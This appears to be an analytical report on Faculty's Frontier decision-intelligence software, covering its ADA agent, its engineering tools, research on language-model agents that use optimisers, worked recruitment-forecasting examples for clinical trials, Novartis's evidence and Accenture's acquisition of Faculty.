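In the production example Sportelli describes, the manufacturer first has to define the decision. Sportelli says that "improve supply chain planning" is too broad to measure, whereas dividing next year's volume between the factories has an owner, a baseline and a measurable outcome. The baseline might be the current division of work.

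The team would then use the Decision Space to examine its options. ADA, Frontier's AI agent, monitors business events, answers questions and runs what-if scenarios, according to Faculty's *Your AI Decision Agent*. A planner might ask what would happen if one factory closed for a month. When the firm has to choose, ADA calls the optimisation engine and presents a proposal with an estimated impact and a level of confidence. If that confidence level comes from the same twin, it will reflect the twin's errors. The shop in the stock example would see 80% when the true figure was 44%.

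ADA can also call on specialist agents, which provide benchmarks and information about competitors. Frontier 3 came with one such agent, for clinical trials. Faculty said at the launch that agents for supply chains, operations and finance would follow. Those would be more useful to a manufacturer.

In Sportelli's account, the operations and finance teams then test the proposal's assumptions, weigh the trade-offs, and accept, change or reject it. They also agree on the expected savings and who will carry out the changes. The Decision Space records the decision, the reasons for it, the actions due, and the expected and actual outcomes.

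This record could be one of Frontier's more valuable features. Oliver recalls asking a large drug company whether its decisions about trial design in the previous quarter had shortened its time to market. Nobody could say, because the company had not recorded what it decided, what alternatives it considered or what it did next. With a record, a firm could compare the expected and actual savings from 50 decisions and find out whether its twin tends to overestimate savings. To reproduce a recommendation, an auditor would also need the version of the twin and the data used to produce it. Faculty promises "full audit trails" but doesn't say whether they include the version and the data.

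After the decision, data from the firm's planning and finance systems show whether the factories made the change and what it cost. If a factory has less capacity than the model assumed, the next scenario uses the actual capacity as a constraint. If managers accepted a smaller saving to keep products available, later recommendations can reflect that preference. This is sensible if the managers had a good reason, but if they were merely being cautious, the optimiser's recommendations would become more cautious without good reason.

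Faculty calls the resulting measure Return on Decision. It links each recommendation to what the firm did and to how the result compared with the baseline. The discount problem applies here too. If production costs fall by 6% after the change but energy prices fell in the same year, a firm that compares its costs with last year's will credit the decision with savings that would have happened anyway. To measure the return on the decision, the firm needs a credible estimate of what its costs would have been without the change.

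All of this can run in the customer's own Amazon or Microsoft cloud account, through a component called Frontier Fabric. Faculty says the customer still owns its data and models and controls its computing resources. This should make Frontier easier to approve in firms that cannot send commercial or medical records to a supplier. The launch announcement and ADA's product page don't name the language model behind ADA or say whether it also runs inside the customer's account. A security team would need to know both, because a planner's questions can reveal as much as the data.

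### Tools for the engineers

A Decision Space depends on a twin that engineers build and maintain in the Developer Studio. There they can view and edit the twin's structure, connect it to data and publish an application for business users. Faculty's *Decision Engineer Tooling and Workflows* lists ready-made connections to the data platforms Databricks and Snowflake, templates, and AI agents that explore a new dataset. The tools for clinical trial teams that Faculty announced in June 2026 are a version of this Studio.

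The most important choices behind a recommendation are also likely to be made in the Studio. Whoever sets up the optimiser decides, for example, that a missed sale costs £4 and a leftover unit £1. A business user who sees only the proposed stock level may not know that these numbers exist. Faculty says the Studio lets technical teams and business staff refine the decision logic together, which would help if the business staff take part.

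Faculty launched the Frontier Plug-in Marketplace on 23 April to let engineers reuse work (Faculty, 2026). Its plug-ins cover tasks such as importing data, running machine learning models, managing decisions and validating models. Customers can also write and share their own. Faculty reviews every plug-in and gives it a version number. Customers choose when to upgrade, so they can keep a version they have tested.

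Reuse saves effort and can improve quality, since a component that ten firms use has had more testing than a new one. But a mistake in a popular plug-in reaches every firm that installed it, and a forecasting method that suits one company's customers may not suit another's. Faculty did not say in its announcement how many plug-ins were available or what its reviews check. It said that teams could adopt them "in minutes, not days", which is plausible for installation but not for confirming that a plug-in works on a new customer's data.

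These tools also help Faculty's business. Oliver warns that companies which write custom software for every client can become expensive consultancies. He says Faculty deliberately built reusable frameworks for common decisions in drug development, although these are harder to sell at first than unlimited customisation. The Studio and the Marketplace also fit Faculty's plan to make Frontier easier to deploy without Faculty's engineers. They may do little for a customer whose data are in poor order.

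### What ADA may do by itself

According to Faculty, ADA carries out monitoring and analysis, flags policy breaches and emerging risks, makes and explains recommendations, and refers matters to people when necessary. Sportelli's September 2026 account also leaves the decision to the operations and finance teams. The most natural reading is that people decide whether to act on ADA's proposals.

Other statements leave room for automation. In 2022, before ADA existed, Feige wrote that customers could automate many "micro-decisions" and leave the complex ones to people. In 2023 Faculty said that a twin could automate things "if desired", but less than three months later it used the slogan "always driven by you". All three statements would be consistent with a system that makes small decisions by itself, such as reordering screws, and asks a manager about large ones, such as moving production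 between countries.

The pages on ADA don't specify whether it can place an order, change a production plan or alter any other system without approval. They also don't specify who sets its permissions, what triggers a referral to a person, or what happens if nobody responds. These details determine how much harm an error could do. If ADA can only propose a stock level, a planner has a chance to reject a bad one, but if it can also place orders, the same error could affect 10,000 products before anyone checks.

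A supplier can describe these limits briefly. The Digital Twin Consortium, an industry group, has promoted a system for process plants that passes each candidate action through a physical simulation, a causal model and a set of fixed safety checks. The system carries out the action by itself, recommends it to an operator or holds it back, depending partly on its confidence in the result. A plant manager can learn from this description that some actions will happen without approval, although the description does not prove that the system is safe.

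Faculty says ADA cuts the clicks needed to identify an issue from about ten to one, which it calls "10× efficiency", and the time to a decision from minutes to seconds. It doesn't describe a test, the users or the task. If the figures are right, the added speed could help a planner who checks hundreds of products a day, or a firm that loses money while it waits for a decision.

However, the figures for time and clicks don't measure the quality of the decisions. A planner could order 1,084 units within seconds and still run short most of the time. Sportelli similarly argues that counts of logins, sessions and scenario runs can't show whether costs came down, and the same is true of clicks. The time may even be saved by skipping checks that the operations and finance teams are supposed to do.

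### Research on agents that use simulators and optimisers

Faculty's pages on ADA report no tests of its recommendations. Researchers have tested other systems in which a language model uses a simulator, a formula or an optimiser, and their results suggest where such a design is likely to succeed or fail.

In the simplest arrangement, the language model translates a planner's question into code, and an optimiser calculates the answer. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes a system of this kind for questions such as how much costs would rise if total demand grew by 15%, or whether the firm could still meet demand without a certain factory. The firm's data don't have to pass through the language model, which helps with confidentiality. The weak point is the translation. If the code raises demand for one product instead of all of them, the optimiser's answer will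 be exact but won't apply to the question the planner asked.

An agent can also design its own experiments in a simulator. In *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) built such a system with the drug company AstraZeneca to advise on growing crystals of a medicine. The agents changed one setting at a time and compared the results. Asked how to grow crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres, the language model alone suggested slowing the cooling from 5.25 °C an hour to about 3 °C. In the simulator, faster cooling gave larger crystals, so the full system recommended cooling faster than 5.25 °C an hour.

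The two answers are opposite, and the simulator's is better only if the simulator is accurate for these crystals. The researchers asked two senior specialists to rate how well the system's results and reasoning matched their experience, but did not report growing any crystals to check. They used only five tasks and an old language model, GPT-4o. Changing one setting at a time can also miss combinations, such as faster cooling that works only at a higher starting temperature.

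The larger test by Baek and colleagues concerns stock control, as in the example above. They built 1,320 test cases from invented demand patterns and sales records from the clothing company H&M, and scored each method by its profit as a share of an ideal profit that no real firm could reach. A standard stock formula scored 0.445, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 0.494. Gemini did best, at 0.538, when it was given the formula's recommendation and could override it.

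Each part made up for a weakness in the other. When demand varied randomly around a constant level, the formula scored 0.802 and the language model 0.653, partly because the model treated random noise as trends. When some deliveries never arrived, which the formula could not detect, the formula scored 0.154 and the language model 0.353.

The language model was also surprisingly insensitive to costs. When a shortage cost as much as a leftover unit, the best policy was to cover demand 50% of the time, but the model had stock left over in 74% of periods. When a shortage cost 19 times as much, the target rose to 95%, but the model's figure rose only to 76%, while the formula's went from 47% to 60%. Delivery delays mean that no method could match the targets exactly. These results support the design Faculty describes for ADA, an agent that leaves the calculation to an optimiser.

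Baek and colleagues also tested what role people should play, using a classroom game with 69 volunteers. The language model and formula scored 0.482 without human help. The score rose to 0.534 when a person saw their recommendation and made the final decision, but fell to 0.464 when the language model decided and the person could only give advice every four rounds. The models were small and fast, and the researchers say stronger ones might narrow or reverse the gap. A manager with hundreds of recommendations to approve may also review each one less carefully than a volunteer playing a game.

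In stock control, the problem is already well defined. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OR-License*, tested whether AI agents can define a problem themselves. They gave 11 leading AI models 31 tasks from real consulting projects worth $3.68 million in total, along with the clients' original documents and a simulated client who could answer questions. They then compared the agents' plans with the ones the clients had accepted from human experts.

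The most successful model, Grok 4.6, satisfied every constraint in 88% of attempts. Its valid plans were almost as good as the experts', and several other models slightly beat the experts on the tasks those models completed. But a plan that breaks a constraint is useless to the client. When Wang and colleagues counted such plans as zero, Grok 4.6 scored 0.87 against the experts' 1, and every other model scored less. Models have improved since, so the gap may be smaller now.

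Many of the mistakes came from setting up the wrong problem, which a better optimiser would not have fixed. Programming and delivery errors were the largest group for only two of the 11 models. Mistakes about the goal, or about what was uncertain and when it would become known, made up 69% of Grok 4.6's errors.

The agents also asked the client for information too early. They asked between 87% and 98% of their questions before writing any code to solve the problem. For some models, later questions were much more likely to fix a problem. When one model had drafted a complete plan that had not yet passed its own checks, 71% of the questions it asked solved a confirmed problem. Drafting a plan can expose a gap in the brief that nobody noticed at the start.

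In Frontier, engineers and business staff can settle the goal, the actions and the constraints before ADA proposes anything, which should avoid many of these errors. This helps less when a planner asks about a situation the team did not foresee, such as a new tariff or the loss of a supplier. ADA may then have to work out which constraints still apply, or recognise that it needs to ask.

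## Planning clinical trials with Frontier

A clinical trial tests a treatment on volunteers, usually in several phases of increasing size. Trial planning is the only use of Frontier that Accenture names in its announcements about Faculty, and the customer is the Swiss drug company Novartis.

A new drug takes about ten years on average to reach the market, and nine in ten drugs that enter development fail, according to Faculty's *Lesson 08 Novartis*. Faculty aims Frontier at the practical side of development rather than at whether a drug works. Even an effective drug can be delayed by a year if the company opens trial sites at too few hospitals or chooses countries with slow regulators.

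### The decisions in a trial

The first decisions go into the protocol, which sets out what the trial will measure, who may join, what dose they will take and how often they will visit. *AI won't fix clinical trials until we redesign how decisions are made* (Kirby, 2026) describes specialists working on the protocol in turn. Doctors and scientists draft the concept, statisticians set the number of patients, operations staff judge whether the plan is feasible, and regulatory staff check it against what regulators expect. Kirby, a vice president at Faculty, argues that the result is a string of compromises that no single person would have chosen.

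The rules on who may join a trial are a typical source of conflict. Excluding patients with weak kidneys might give a clearer result, but it also leaves fewer people to recruit. Skeet (2026), in *Today’s bottleneck isn’t science. It’s execution under real world constraints*, says teams often cannot see this effect while choosing the criteria. Skeet is Frontier's solutions director, and the remedy Faculty sells is a twin that links the criteria to recruitment.

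The company then chooses countries and sites, the hospitals and clinics that recruit and treat patients. Bennur, in *Decision Intelligence for Clinical Trials*, names the therapeutic strategy lead as the main decision-maker on countries, though others influence the choice. The company pays for sites that recruit nobody if it opens too many, and the trial stalls if it opens too few. Hardwick gives the example of a simulation that predicts 14 months of recruitment and attributes 11 of them to one slow regulator. Planners can include a regulator's minimum review time even for a drug that nobody has taken before, because that time doesn't depend on the drug's history.

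Once recruitment begins, managers have to decide whether a slow start is bad luck or a problem. Skeet has often seen companies calculate recruitment differently when they design a study and when they run it, so they can't compare progress with the plan. Using the same twin for both stages would solve this, which is one of the better arguments for Frontier.

The last group of decisions covers all of a company's trials together. For example, a trial might expect 300 patients from 50 sites, 20 of which also host another of the company's trials in the same disease. If patients can join only one trial and divide evenly between the two, the first trial loses half its patients at those 20 sites, and its expected total falls to 240. Two teams that plan separately could each miss this. Faculty says on its product page, *Decision Intelligence for Clinical Trials*, that Frontier models such overlaps,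 along with shared staff and other dependencies. Faculty also offers to help executives choose between trials by their probability of success and their net present value, which is today's value of the money they are expected to earn.

### Why the expected number of sites is too few

Drug companies commonly forecast recruitment with a Poisson-gamma model, which the statisticians Vladimir Anisimov and Valerii Fedorov published in 2007. The model assumes that patients arrive at each site at random, around a steady average rate, as a Poisson process. These rates vary between sites according to a gamma distribution, in which most sites recruit modestly and a few recruit a lot. Lower values of the distribution's shape parameter mean larger differences between sites. Faculty does not say whether Frontier uses this model, so the example below illustrates the problem rather than Frontier's method.

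A company needs 300 patients within a year and opens 50 sites on the first day. The sites recruit an average of six patients each per year, so the expected total is 300. If all the sites had the same rate, the variance of the total would also be 300, because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, and the standard deviation would be about 17.

With a shape of 1.2, differences between the sites add 6² ÷ 1.2 = 30 to each site's variance, raising it from 6 to 36. The variance of the total is then 50 × 36 = 1,800, and the standard deviation is about 42.

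| | All sites alike | Sites differ (shape 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected patients from 50 sites | 300 | 300 |
| Standard deviation | 17 | 42 |
| Total in a bad year (one in ten) | 278 or fewer | 247 or fewer |
| Sites that recruit nobody | 0 | 6 |
| Sites needed for a 90% chance of 300 | 54 | 60 |

Fifty sites give about an even chance of reaching 300. With 60 sites, the expected total rises to 360 and the standard deviation to about 46, so the target of 300 is 1.29 standard deviations below the average and the chance of reaching it is 90%. The company could instead keep its 50 sites and allow about 14 and a half months. A planning tool should help it compare the cost of ten extra sites with the cost of eleven extra weeks.

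Differences between sites account for 1,500 of the 1,800 units of variance. A company that knew every site's true rate in advance could therefore reduce the standard deviation from 42 to 17, but no further. It could also choose better sites, since the better half supply about 82% of the patients in this example.

Knowing how the sites compare with each other does not help if the average recruitment rate is wrong. For example, a rival drug might reach the market and make patients everywhere less willing to join a trial. This is the same problem as the bad batch of material in the inspection example. If the average rate is typically wrong by 20% at all sites at once, the standard deviation for 50 sites rises to about 74, and 60 sites have only about a 76% chance of recruiting 300 patients, compared with the 90% that a planning tool would report if it ignored this error.

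Real sites also open at different times, have limited capacity and turn away patients who fail screening. *Time Travel into the Future of Clinical Trial Enrollment Design* (Biller, Mokashi and colleagues, 2019) describes a discrete-event simulation, built at the software company SAS, that includes all three features. Experts supply a minimum, a most likely and a maximum value for each input, such as the delay before a site opens. In a made-up trial with ten busy sites, 5,000 runs gave an average of 889 patients in a year and a 10% chance of fewer than 780. Site capacity was the most influential input, especially at two of the ten sites, so a manager would know to contact those two first.

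Biller and colleagues also give a range of 887 to 892 patients for the simulated average. This is not a forecast range for the trial itself, because running the program more times would narrow it without making the trial any more predictable.

### When recruitment falls behind

Managers can also use the Poisson-gamma model to learn from a trial in progress. The best estimate of a site's yearly rate combines what the company knew at the start with what the site has done since. In the example, it is (1.2 + patients so far) ÷ (0.2 + years open), where 0.2 is the shape, 1.2, divided by the average rate, 6.

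A site that has recruited nobody in six months has an estimated rate of 1.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.7 patients a year. It might still recruit someone, but it probably isn't worth waiting for. A site that has recruited six patients in the same time has an estimated rate of 10.3 a year. Doubling its six-month total would give 12, which is too high on average because some of its success was probably luck.

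If all 50 sites together have recruited 120 patients after six months, against a plan of 150, the model predicts about 129 more by the end of the year, for a total of 249. The chance of reaching 300 without a change is less than one in a thousand. If new sites could start at once, 17 would close the gap on average, because each would recruit three patients in the remaining half year. If they took three months to open, the company would need 34. In the SAS example, the most likely delay before a site opened ranged from 45 to 180 days, so three months is not a pessimistic assumption.

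Early warning is therefore very valuable, and Faculty presents it as one of Frontier's main benefits. Managers can use the product to simulate opening more sites, changing the recruitment targets or relaxing the rules on who may join. Relaxing the rules can speed up recruitment, but it also changes which patients the results apply to, and a simulation of recruitment alone will not show that effect.

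### What Frontier adds

A company can fit a Poisson-gamma model with ordinary statistical software. Frontier adds a link between such a forecast and the decisions before and after it. Faculty describes a twin that tracks each country's approval, each site's opening and patient screening, and adds up the results for the trial and the whole portfolio. In principle, a doctor could relax one entry criterion and see the effect on the finish date and the budget.

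Two additions are specific to clinical trials. The first is the Clinical Trials Scout Agent, the specialist agent that Faculty released with Frontier 3 in October 2025. A planner could use it to find rival trials that are recruiting the same patients, if it has good data on those trials. Faculty did not say in the announcement which sources the agent uses or how often it misses a trial.

The second is the Life Sciences Developer Studio, a version of the engineers' Developer Studio. Faculty launched the life sciences version on 16 June 2026 for all Frontier customers in the industry. Its AI agents compare a customer's trial management system, the log of site openings and the list of patients who joined to look for discrepancies.

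Such discrepancies can badly distort a forecast. If a site has recruited three patients by the end of June and the trial management system shows that it opened on 1 March, it appears to recruit nine patients a year. If the site could not accept patients until 1 May, its rate is 18 a year. A planner who relied on the March date might close one of the best sites in the trial.

### What falls from ten weeks to ten minutes

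Faculty claims on its product page, under the heading "Proven Impact", that Frontier reduces "trial planning cycles from 10 weeks to ~10 minutes". The page doesn't name a customer or a trial, or define a planning cycle. Its only explanation for the saving is that Frontier generates and compares design scenarios quickly.

Accounts also differ on how long the work took before Frontier. Metherell writes in *The Execution Gap*, an industry report by the organisers of a drug development conference, that the time needed to create scenarios fell from ten days to ten minutes. The report draws on interviews with or talks by Faculty's Skeet and Oliver. The ten days and the ten weeks could both be right if a team normally went through five rounds of changes and each took ten working days. The ten minutes would then cover the calculation in one round, while the ten weeks would cover all five rounds and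 the meetings between them.

Kirby's article supports this reading. It opens with an imagined drug company in 2032 that has rebuilt its whole organisation around AI. Even that company needs a day for a plan that once took six months, so ten minutes in 2026 can hardly include agreeing on a protocol.

How much a company gains depends on how much of the ten weeks it spent waiting for calculations. If analysts needed four of the weeks and discussion took the other six, instant calculations would reduce ten weeks to six. They might also shorten the discussion, since a team can settle a question in the meeting where it comes up instead of postponing it to the next one. According to Metherell, teams with a computational twin can examine hundreds of scenarios instead of tens. That is an advantage, although the winning scenario's score will tend to be too high, as with the production plans.

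Planners could get fast answers before Frontier 3. In 2019 Biller and colleagues trained a neural network on 170,000 results from their simulation so that planners could get estimates for new scenarios almost immediately. Gilead Sciences, an American drug company, has built a system in which AI agents gather past data and run a Poisson-gamma model. Metherell reports that recruitment forecasts for two late-stage trials at Gilead had taken about six months of work between departments, and that staff can now get them by talking to the system. Staff review the assumptions at each stage. Yi Hong, who leads the work, mostly credits the company's data, its established statistical model and its study of how people did the task before, rather than the agents.

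Metherell reports a 2024 survey of 302 people in the industry by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. Those already using AI said that it cut the time for a task by 18% on average, across 27 kinds of task. Faculty's figure, a cut of more than 99.9%, may be accurate for the calculations, but someone preparing a business case should probably start from a number much closer to the survey's.

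Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* points out that a trial still has to recruit people and follow them over time. Even with a better plan, a treatment that needs two years of follow-up will still need two years. A better plan could shorten recruitment and prevent amendments, which are formal changes to the protocol after its approval. Faculty claims both benefits for Frontier in the June announcement and on the product page, but cites no completed trial that recruited faster or needed fewer amendments.

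That may simply be because large trials take years, and many of those that teams planned with recent versions of Frontier will still be running. Customers can check forecasts sooner. If Frontier gave 20 trials a 90% chance of reaching their six-month recruitment target, about 18 should have reached it, and a customer could check this within a year.

The only published figure on forecasts comes from Metherell, who mentions a 21% "uplift in forecasting performance" in one deployment of a computational twin. Metherell does not name the company, describe the previous method, or specify whether errors fell by 21% or some other score rose by 21%. If errors fell by 21% in the example with 50 sites, the standard deviation would drop from 42 to about 33, and the trial would need fewer extra sites to reach the same 90% confidence.

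### What Novartis has said

The main account of Novartis's work with Faculty is a chapter in a book Faculty published about its own customers. In it, Shreeram Aradhye, Novartis's president of development and chief medical officer, describes several AI tools. Protocol AI helps people writing a protocol learn from comparable trials, another tool recommends sites, and a third drafts reports for regulators. Faculty writes that trials whose designers used AI were more likely to finish early, and that the sites AI chose have "strong potential" to recruit faster than others.

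These results come from Novartis's AI tools in general. The chapter introduces Frontier afterwards as a way to connect those tools, and describes much of its benefit as still to come, saying it "will let Novartis connect decisions" across departments. Faculty's product page for trial planning quotes Aradhye on how AI can raise the performance of many people towards that of the best, but in the chapter Aradhye was talking about AI in Novartis's trials as a whole.

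The claim about early finishes is also hard to interpret because the chapter doesn't give the number of trials or explain how Faculty or Novartis compared them. If teams tried the new tools first on simpler studies, those studies would have finished early even without the tools.

Novartis has since published *Smarter decisions at scale* (28 July 2026), which says that simulations with "trial computational twins" can help predict the practical effects of a trial's design and let planners test alternatives quickly. The phrase is Faculty's, so this is good evidence that Novartis takes the approach seriously. But the article does not mention Faculty or Frontier, and it reports no results from the simulations.

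Novartis had planning software long before Frontier 3. In 2015 it began work on Nerve Live, a set of AI tools that included the Trial Footprint Optimizer. According to Novartis, staff used the Optimizer to simulate the choice of countries and predict recruitment curves, and used another tool, Sense, to monitor running trials from a control room. Any assessment of what Frontier adds at Novartis would have to compare it with these tools rather than with a spreadsheet.

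Faculty says other drug companies also use Frontier, describing it in *Life Sciences* as "safely deployed at top pharmaceutical organisations" without naming them. The page also lists Novartis, the research company IQVIA and the medical dictionary MedDRA as clients of Faculty's staff, but they may not all use Frontier. Drug companies often keep their suppliers confidential, so the lack of names is weak evidence against the claim.

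### Results from earlier tools

Around 2018, CenterWatch's *Ahead on the Science, Behind on the Tech* reported that Novartis's Trial Footprint Optimizer could improve recruitment by an estimated 15%. Novartis based the estimate on simulations it ran before launching the tool. Luca Finelli, who led the work, said it would take another year or so to gather data on real outcomes. Meanwhile, the number of regular users had grown from about 200 to 2,000, which shows that staff found the tool worth using but not that trials recruited faster.

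Clinical Trial Vanguard, a trade publication, reported on a pilot of a later Novartis system, which Novartis presented at a conference in 2024. The system draws on records of 460,000 trials and gives labels such as "fast starter" to the doctors who run trial sites. In an American trial with about 1,700 patients, doctors labelled as both fast starters and high performers recruited at 3.4 times the median rate. The trial was seeking Black patients, and doctors labelled for representative recruitment enrolled 2.7 times as many of them as their peers did.

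This is better evidence than a simulation, but its strength depends on when the doctors got their labels. In any trial, some sites recruit far more than others. In the example with 50 sites, about 7% have a rate at least 3.4 times the median without help from AI. If Novartis assigned the labels before the trial, the result suggests its system can identify such sites in advance, which would be very valuable. If it assigned or adjusted them afterwards, the result shows only that good recruiters recruited well. The article doesn't say when Novartis assigned the labels or how many doctors had both.

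A company could test whether the software or its experienced staff choose better sites by ranking all the candidates before a trial, opening some sites the software recommends and some the staff prefer, and comparing how many patients each group of sites recruits. This would take no longer than the trial. It would also suit Frontier because the Decision Space already records what the software recommended and what people chose.

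### What drug regulators cover

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft excludes AI used for operational efficiency, such as allocating resources, if it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. The FDA can change the draft before making it final, so companies relying on the exclusion should check the current text. In a 2024 paper, the European Medicines Agency likewise asked for the most scrutiny where AI poses a high risk to patients or strongly influences a regulator's decision.

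The FDA's exclusion would cover much of what Frontier does in a trial. Forecasting when a site will open or deciding between 50 and 60 sites affects the company's costs and schedule, and a mistake mostly causes delay. But Faculty also offers to optimise the study's design and simulate changes to the rules on who may join. If Frontier recommends admitting patients with weaker kidneys because recruitment is slow, that could affect both their safety and the reliability of the results, and the exclusion would no longer clearly apply.

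The ordinary rules still apply to the trial in either case. A company that wants to admit those patients has to amend the protocol, and regulators and ethics committees will judge the change on its medical reasons, not on a forecast that it would save three months.

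## How Accenture is taking Frontier into its products

Accenture became Faculty's preferred implementation partner for Frontier in December 2023, two years before it agreed to buy the company. An implementation partner installs another firm's software for clients, connecting it to their data, adapting it to the way they work, and training their staff. The arrangement suited both sides because Frontier took skilled work to deploy and Faculty had only a few hundred people to do it. ITPro's *Accenture acquires Faculty, poaches CEO in bid to drive client AI adoption* mentioned this partnership when the companies announced the purchase on 6 January 2026.

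When the purchase closed on 16 March, Warner became chief technology officer of Accenture and a member of its Global Management Committee. He also remained head of Faculty. Holding both jobs should help Frontier get attention inside a very large company. But it also means that he shapes Accenture's technology strategy, which includes other companies' products, while running the business that makes one of Accenture's own.

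### What Accenture paid

Accenture did not disclose the terms. Press reports put the price at about $1 billion, and the same figure appears in the URL of a post about the deal on CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, a forum for investment professionals. Neither source is strong evidence, but Accenture's accounts allow a rough check.

Accenture's quarterly reports to the American markets regulator give a single total for acquisitions too small to matter individually. Accenture's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 28 February gives a total of $1,857 million for the financial year so far, and its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 31 May gives $2,815 million. The difference of $959 million covers Faculty and everything else Accenture bought that spring.

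Between the two reports, Accenture added about $860 million of goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the assets accountants can identify separately. The division for Europe, the Middle East and Africa accounted for 98% of the increase. This is consistent with one large purchase in London, but also with several smaller ones in the region.

Faculty therefore probably cost less than $960 million by this measure. The reported $1 billion could still be right, because the totals exclude any cash the acquired companies held, and because payments that depend on staff staying in their jobs usually count as wages rather than part of the price.

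Frontier's existing software seems to have been a small part of the value. In its accounts for 31 May, Accenture valued all the technology it had acquired from other companies at $127 million after write-downs. If that includes Frontier's code, the code's value in the accounts is at most $127 million. Most of the rest is goodwill, which includes the value of skilled staff and of the business Accenture expects to win with them. Goodwill also includes hopes for future versions of a product, so Accenture may expect more from Frontier than the value recorded for its code, but the accounts are consistent with Accenture mainly wanting Faculty's people.

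A price of $1 billion would be about five days of Accenture's revenue. It would also be a third of the $3 billion that Accenture's finance chief expected to spend on acquisitions for the year, The Stack (2026) reported.

### Four kinds of integration

Accenture said in its March announcement that Frontier "joins Accenture's suite of products" for making better and faster decisions. Bloomberg had reported in January that Accenture would offer Frontier, and eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* expected it to become part of a portfolio of decision intelligence tools. ITPro went further, writing that Accenture would integrate Frontier with its "core product suites".

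These phrases could mean four things. Accenture could sell Frontier to its clients, or its consultants could install it for them. Its engineers could connect Frontier to Accenture's other software so that data and results pass between them automatically. Or they could merge Frontier into another product, with one interface and one codebase, and stop selling it separately. Selling a finished product takes little engineering, while merging two products can take years.

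| | Promised in the announcements? | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling Frontier | Yes | Frontier is on sale, but Accenture has published no sales figures |
| Installing it for clients | Yes, since 2023 | Joint work for drug companies, including Novartis |
| Connecting it to other Accenture products | Not explicitly | No connection announced |
| Merging it into them | No | Frontier is still a separate product |

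The evidence is strongest for installation. Accenture said in March that it was already working with Faculty on clinical trials for companies such as Novartis. Accenture mentioned this work directly after Frontier, so the work probably involves the product, but it did not say which company installed what.

In the March announcement, Accenture described the suite as "connecting data, AI models and business processes into a unified system". That description covers what the products are supposed to do for a client and does not commit Accenture to connecting them to one another. If Accenture does want to connect them, Frontier's Plug-in Marketplace would be a natural place to start, since customers can already write and share their own plug-ins there.

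Accenture also did not name any other products in the suite. Several of its products might belong there, such as AI Refinery, a platform for building AI agents, and the AI Hub Platform, which came out of its Japanese business. Without a list, a client cannot tell whether Frontier fills a gap or duplicates something Accenture already sells.

The product still carries Faculty's name, though less consistently than before. Accenture called it "Faculty Frontier" in January and "Frontier" in March, when it described it as Faculty's product. Faculty announced the Marketplace in April and the life sciences tools in June under its own name. A new name would probably be one of the first visible signs that Accenture was merging Frontier into something else.

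Accenture's financial results are little help in judging how well Frontier sells, because the company does not report revenue by product. The Stack reported that Accenture would also stop giving separate results for advanced AI. According to Fairfield (2026), in *Accenture CEO*, chief executive Julie Sweet said on the 1 October results call that more than 400 clients had begun their first advanced AI work with the company during the year. That number covers many kinds of AI. Sweet named large-scale "reinventions", work with partners, and data and AI as the quarter's main sources of growth.

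Accenture's investor day followed two weeks later. The company aimed for mid-single-digit growth in each of the next two financial years and faster growth after that, according to Business Standard's *Accenture bets on AI, targets mid-single-digit growth for next two years* (2026). These targets do not separate out Frontier's contribution either.

Frontier's absence from the headline numbers is weak evidence that it is selling badly, because even a very successful Frontier would be hard to see in them. Accenture had revenue of $74.2 billion in the 2026 financial year and more than 9,000 clients, according to its *Fact Sheet*. To add 1% to that revenue, Frontier would have to bring in $742 million a year. If one client in a hundred bought it, each of those 90 clients would have to pay more than $8 million a year.

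### Custom systems, partners' products and Frontier

Accenture intends to combine systems it builds for individual clients, its partners' products and its own software. When Accenture completed its acquisition of Faculty, Manish Sharma, its chief strategy and services officer, said it would combine its existing AI capabilities with Faculty's staff and "products like Frontier". Accenture's fact sheet lists consulting, managed services (running a client's systems or operations for it), its own platforms and, "increasingly, software" among its offerings.

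The manufacturer that has to divide its production between factories could use all three. It might keep its data on a partner's platform, such as Snowflake. Faculty's data scientists might build a custom model to forecast demand for its unusual products. Frontier could then simulate the network and recommend how much each factory should make, and a partner's AI agents might enter the approved plan into the factories' systems. One firm would be responsible to the client for the whole arrangement, which is valuable when the four pieces of software give different figures for a factory's capacity.

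Accenture has a financial reason to include more software in what it sells. Its revenue is about $91,000 for each of its 814,000 people. A consultancy usually has to add people to increase revenue, while a software company can sell the same code to another customer at little extra cost. This difference matters more if AI lets clients do some of the work they now pay consultants to do.

However, Accenture's two sources of income conflict. Before Accenture bought it, Faculty planned to make Frontier easier to deploy without Faculty's engineers. If an installation that took 1,000 days of consultants' time took only 200, Accenture would lose 800 days of fees on each one and have to sell five times as many to keep its consultants equally busy. It may accept this because a rival with a simpler product would otherwise take the work. But a consultant whose bonus depends on hours billed has less reason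 to want a simple Frontier than Faculty had when it was independent.

### Partners that are also rivals

Three days after completing the purchase, Accenture told investors it expected to more than double its work with newer AI and data partners, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026). Accenture also has long-standing partnerships with Microsoft and Google.

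Palantir's Foundry overlaps with Frontier the most. It connects an organisation's data to its operations and can support decisions like the ones Frontier models. A client that has already built its planning system in Foundry would need a good reason to pay for Frontier as well, and Accenture's consultants may earn more by extending the client's existing Foundry system.

Other partners supply technology that Frontier needs. An agent like ADA needs a language model, and Anthropic, which has a separate agreement with Accenture, sells them. Frontier can run in a customer's Microsoft cloud account, so a sale of Frontier may also bring business to Microsoft. But Microsoft and Google both sell tools for forecasting and for building AI agents, which some clients will find good enough.

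Consultancies have handled such conflicts for decades. They install competing accounting systems for different clients, and a client may value an adviser who knows several products. Neutrality is harder for Accenture when it owns one of the products, because it now earns licence fees if a client selects Frontier. A client who asks Accenture which tool to buy should also ask how the firm is paid for each one.

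In practice, Accenture probably has more reason to favour its partners. Work with its ten largest partners accounted for more than 60% of its revenue in the 2026 financial year, according to *Accenture PLC Earnings*, a summary by the market research company AlphaSense. Accenture would take a large risk by selling Frontier in competition with their products. It is more likely to sell Frontier where no large partner offers an obvious alternative, which may include clinical trial planning.

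### OpenAI's product called Frontier

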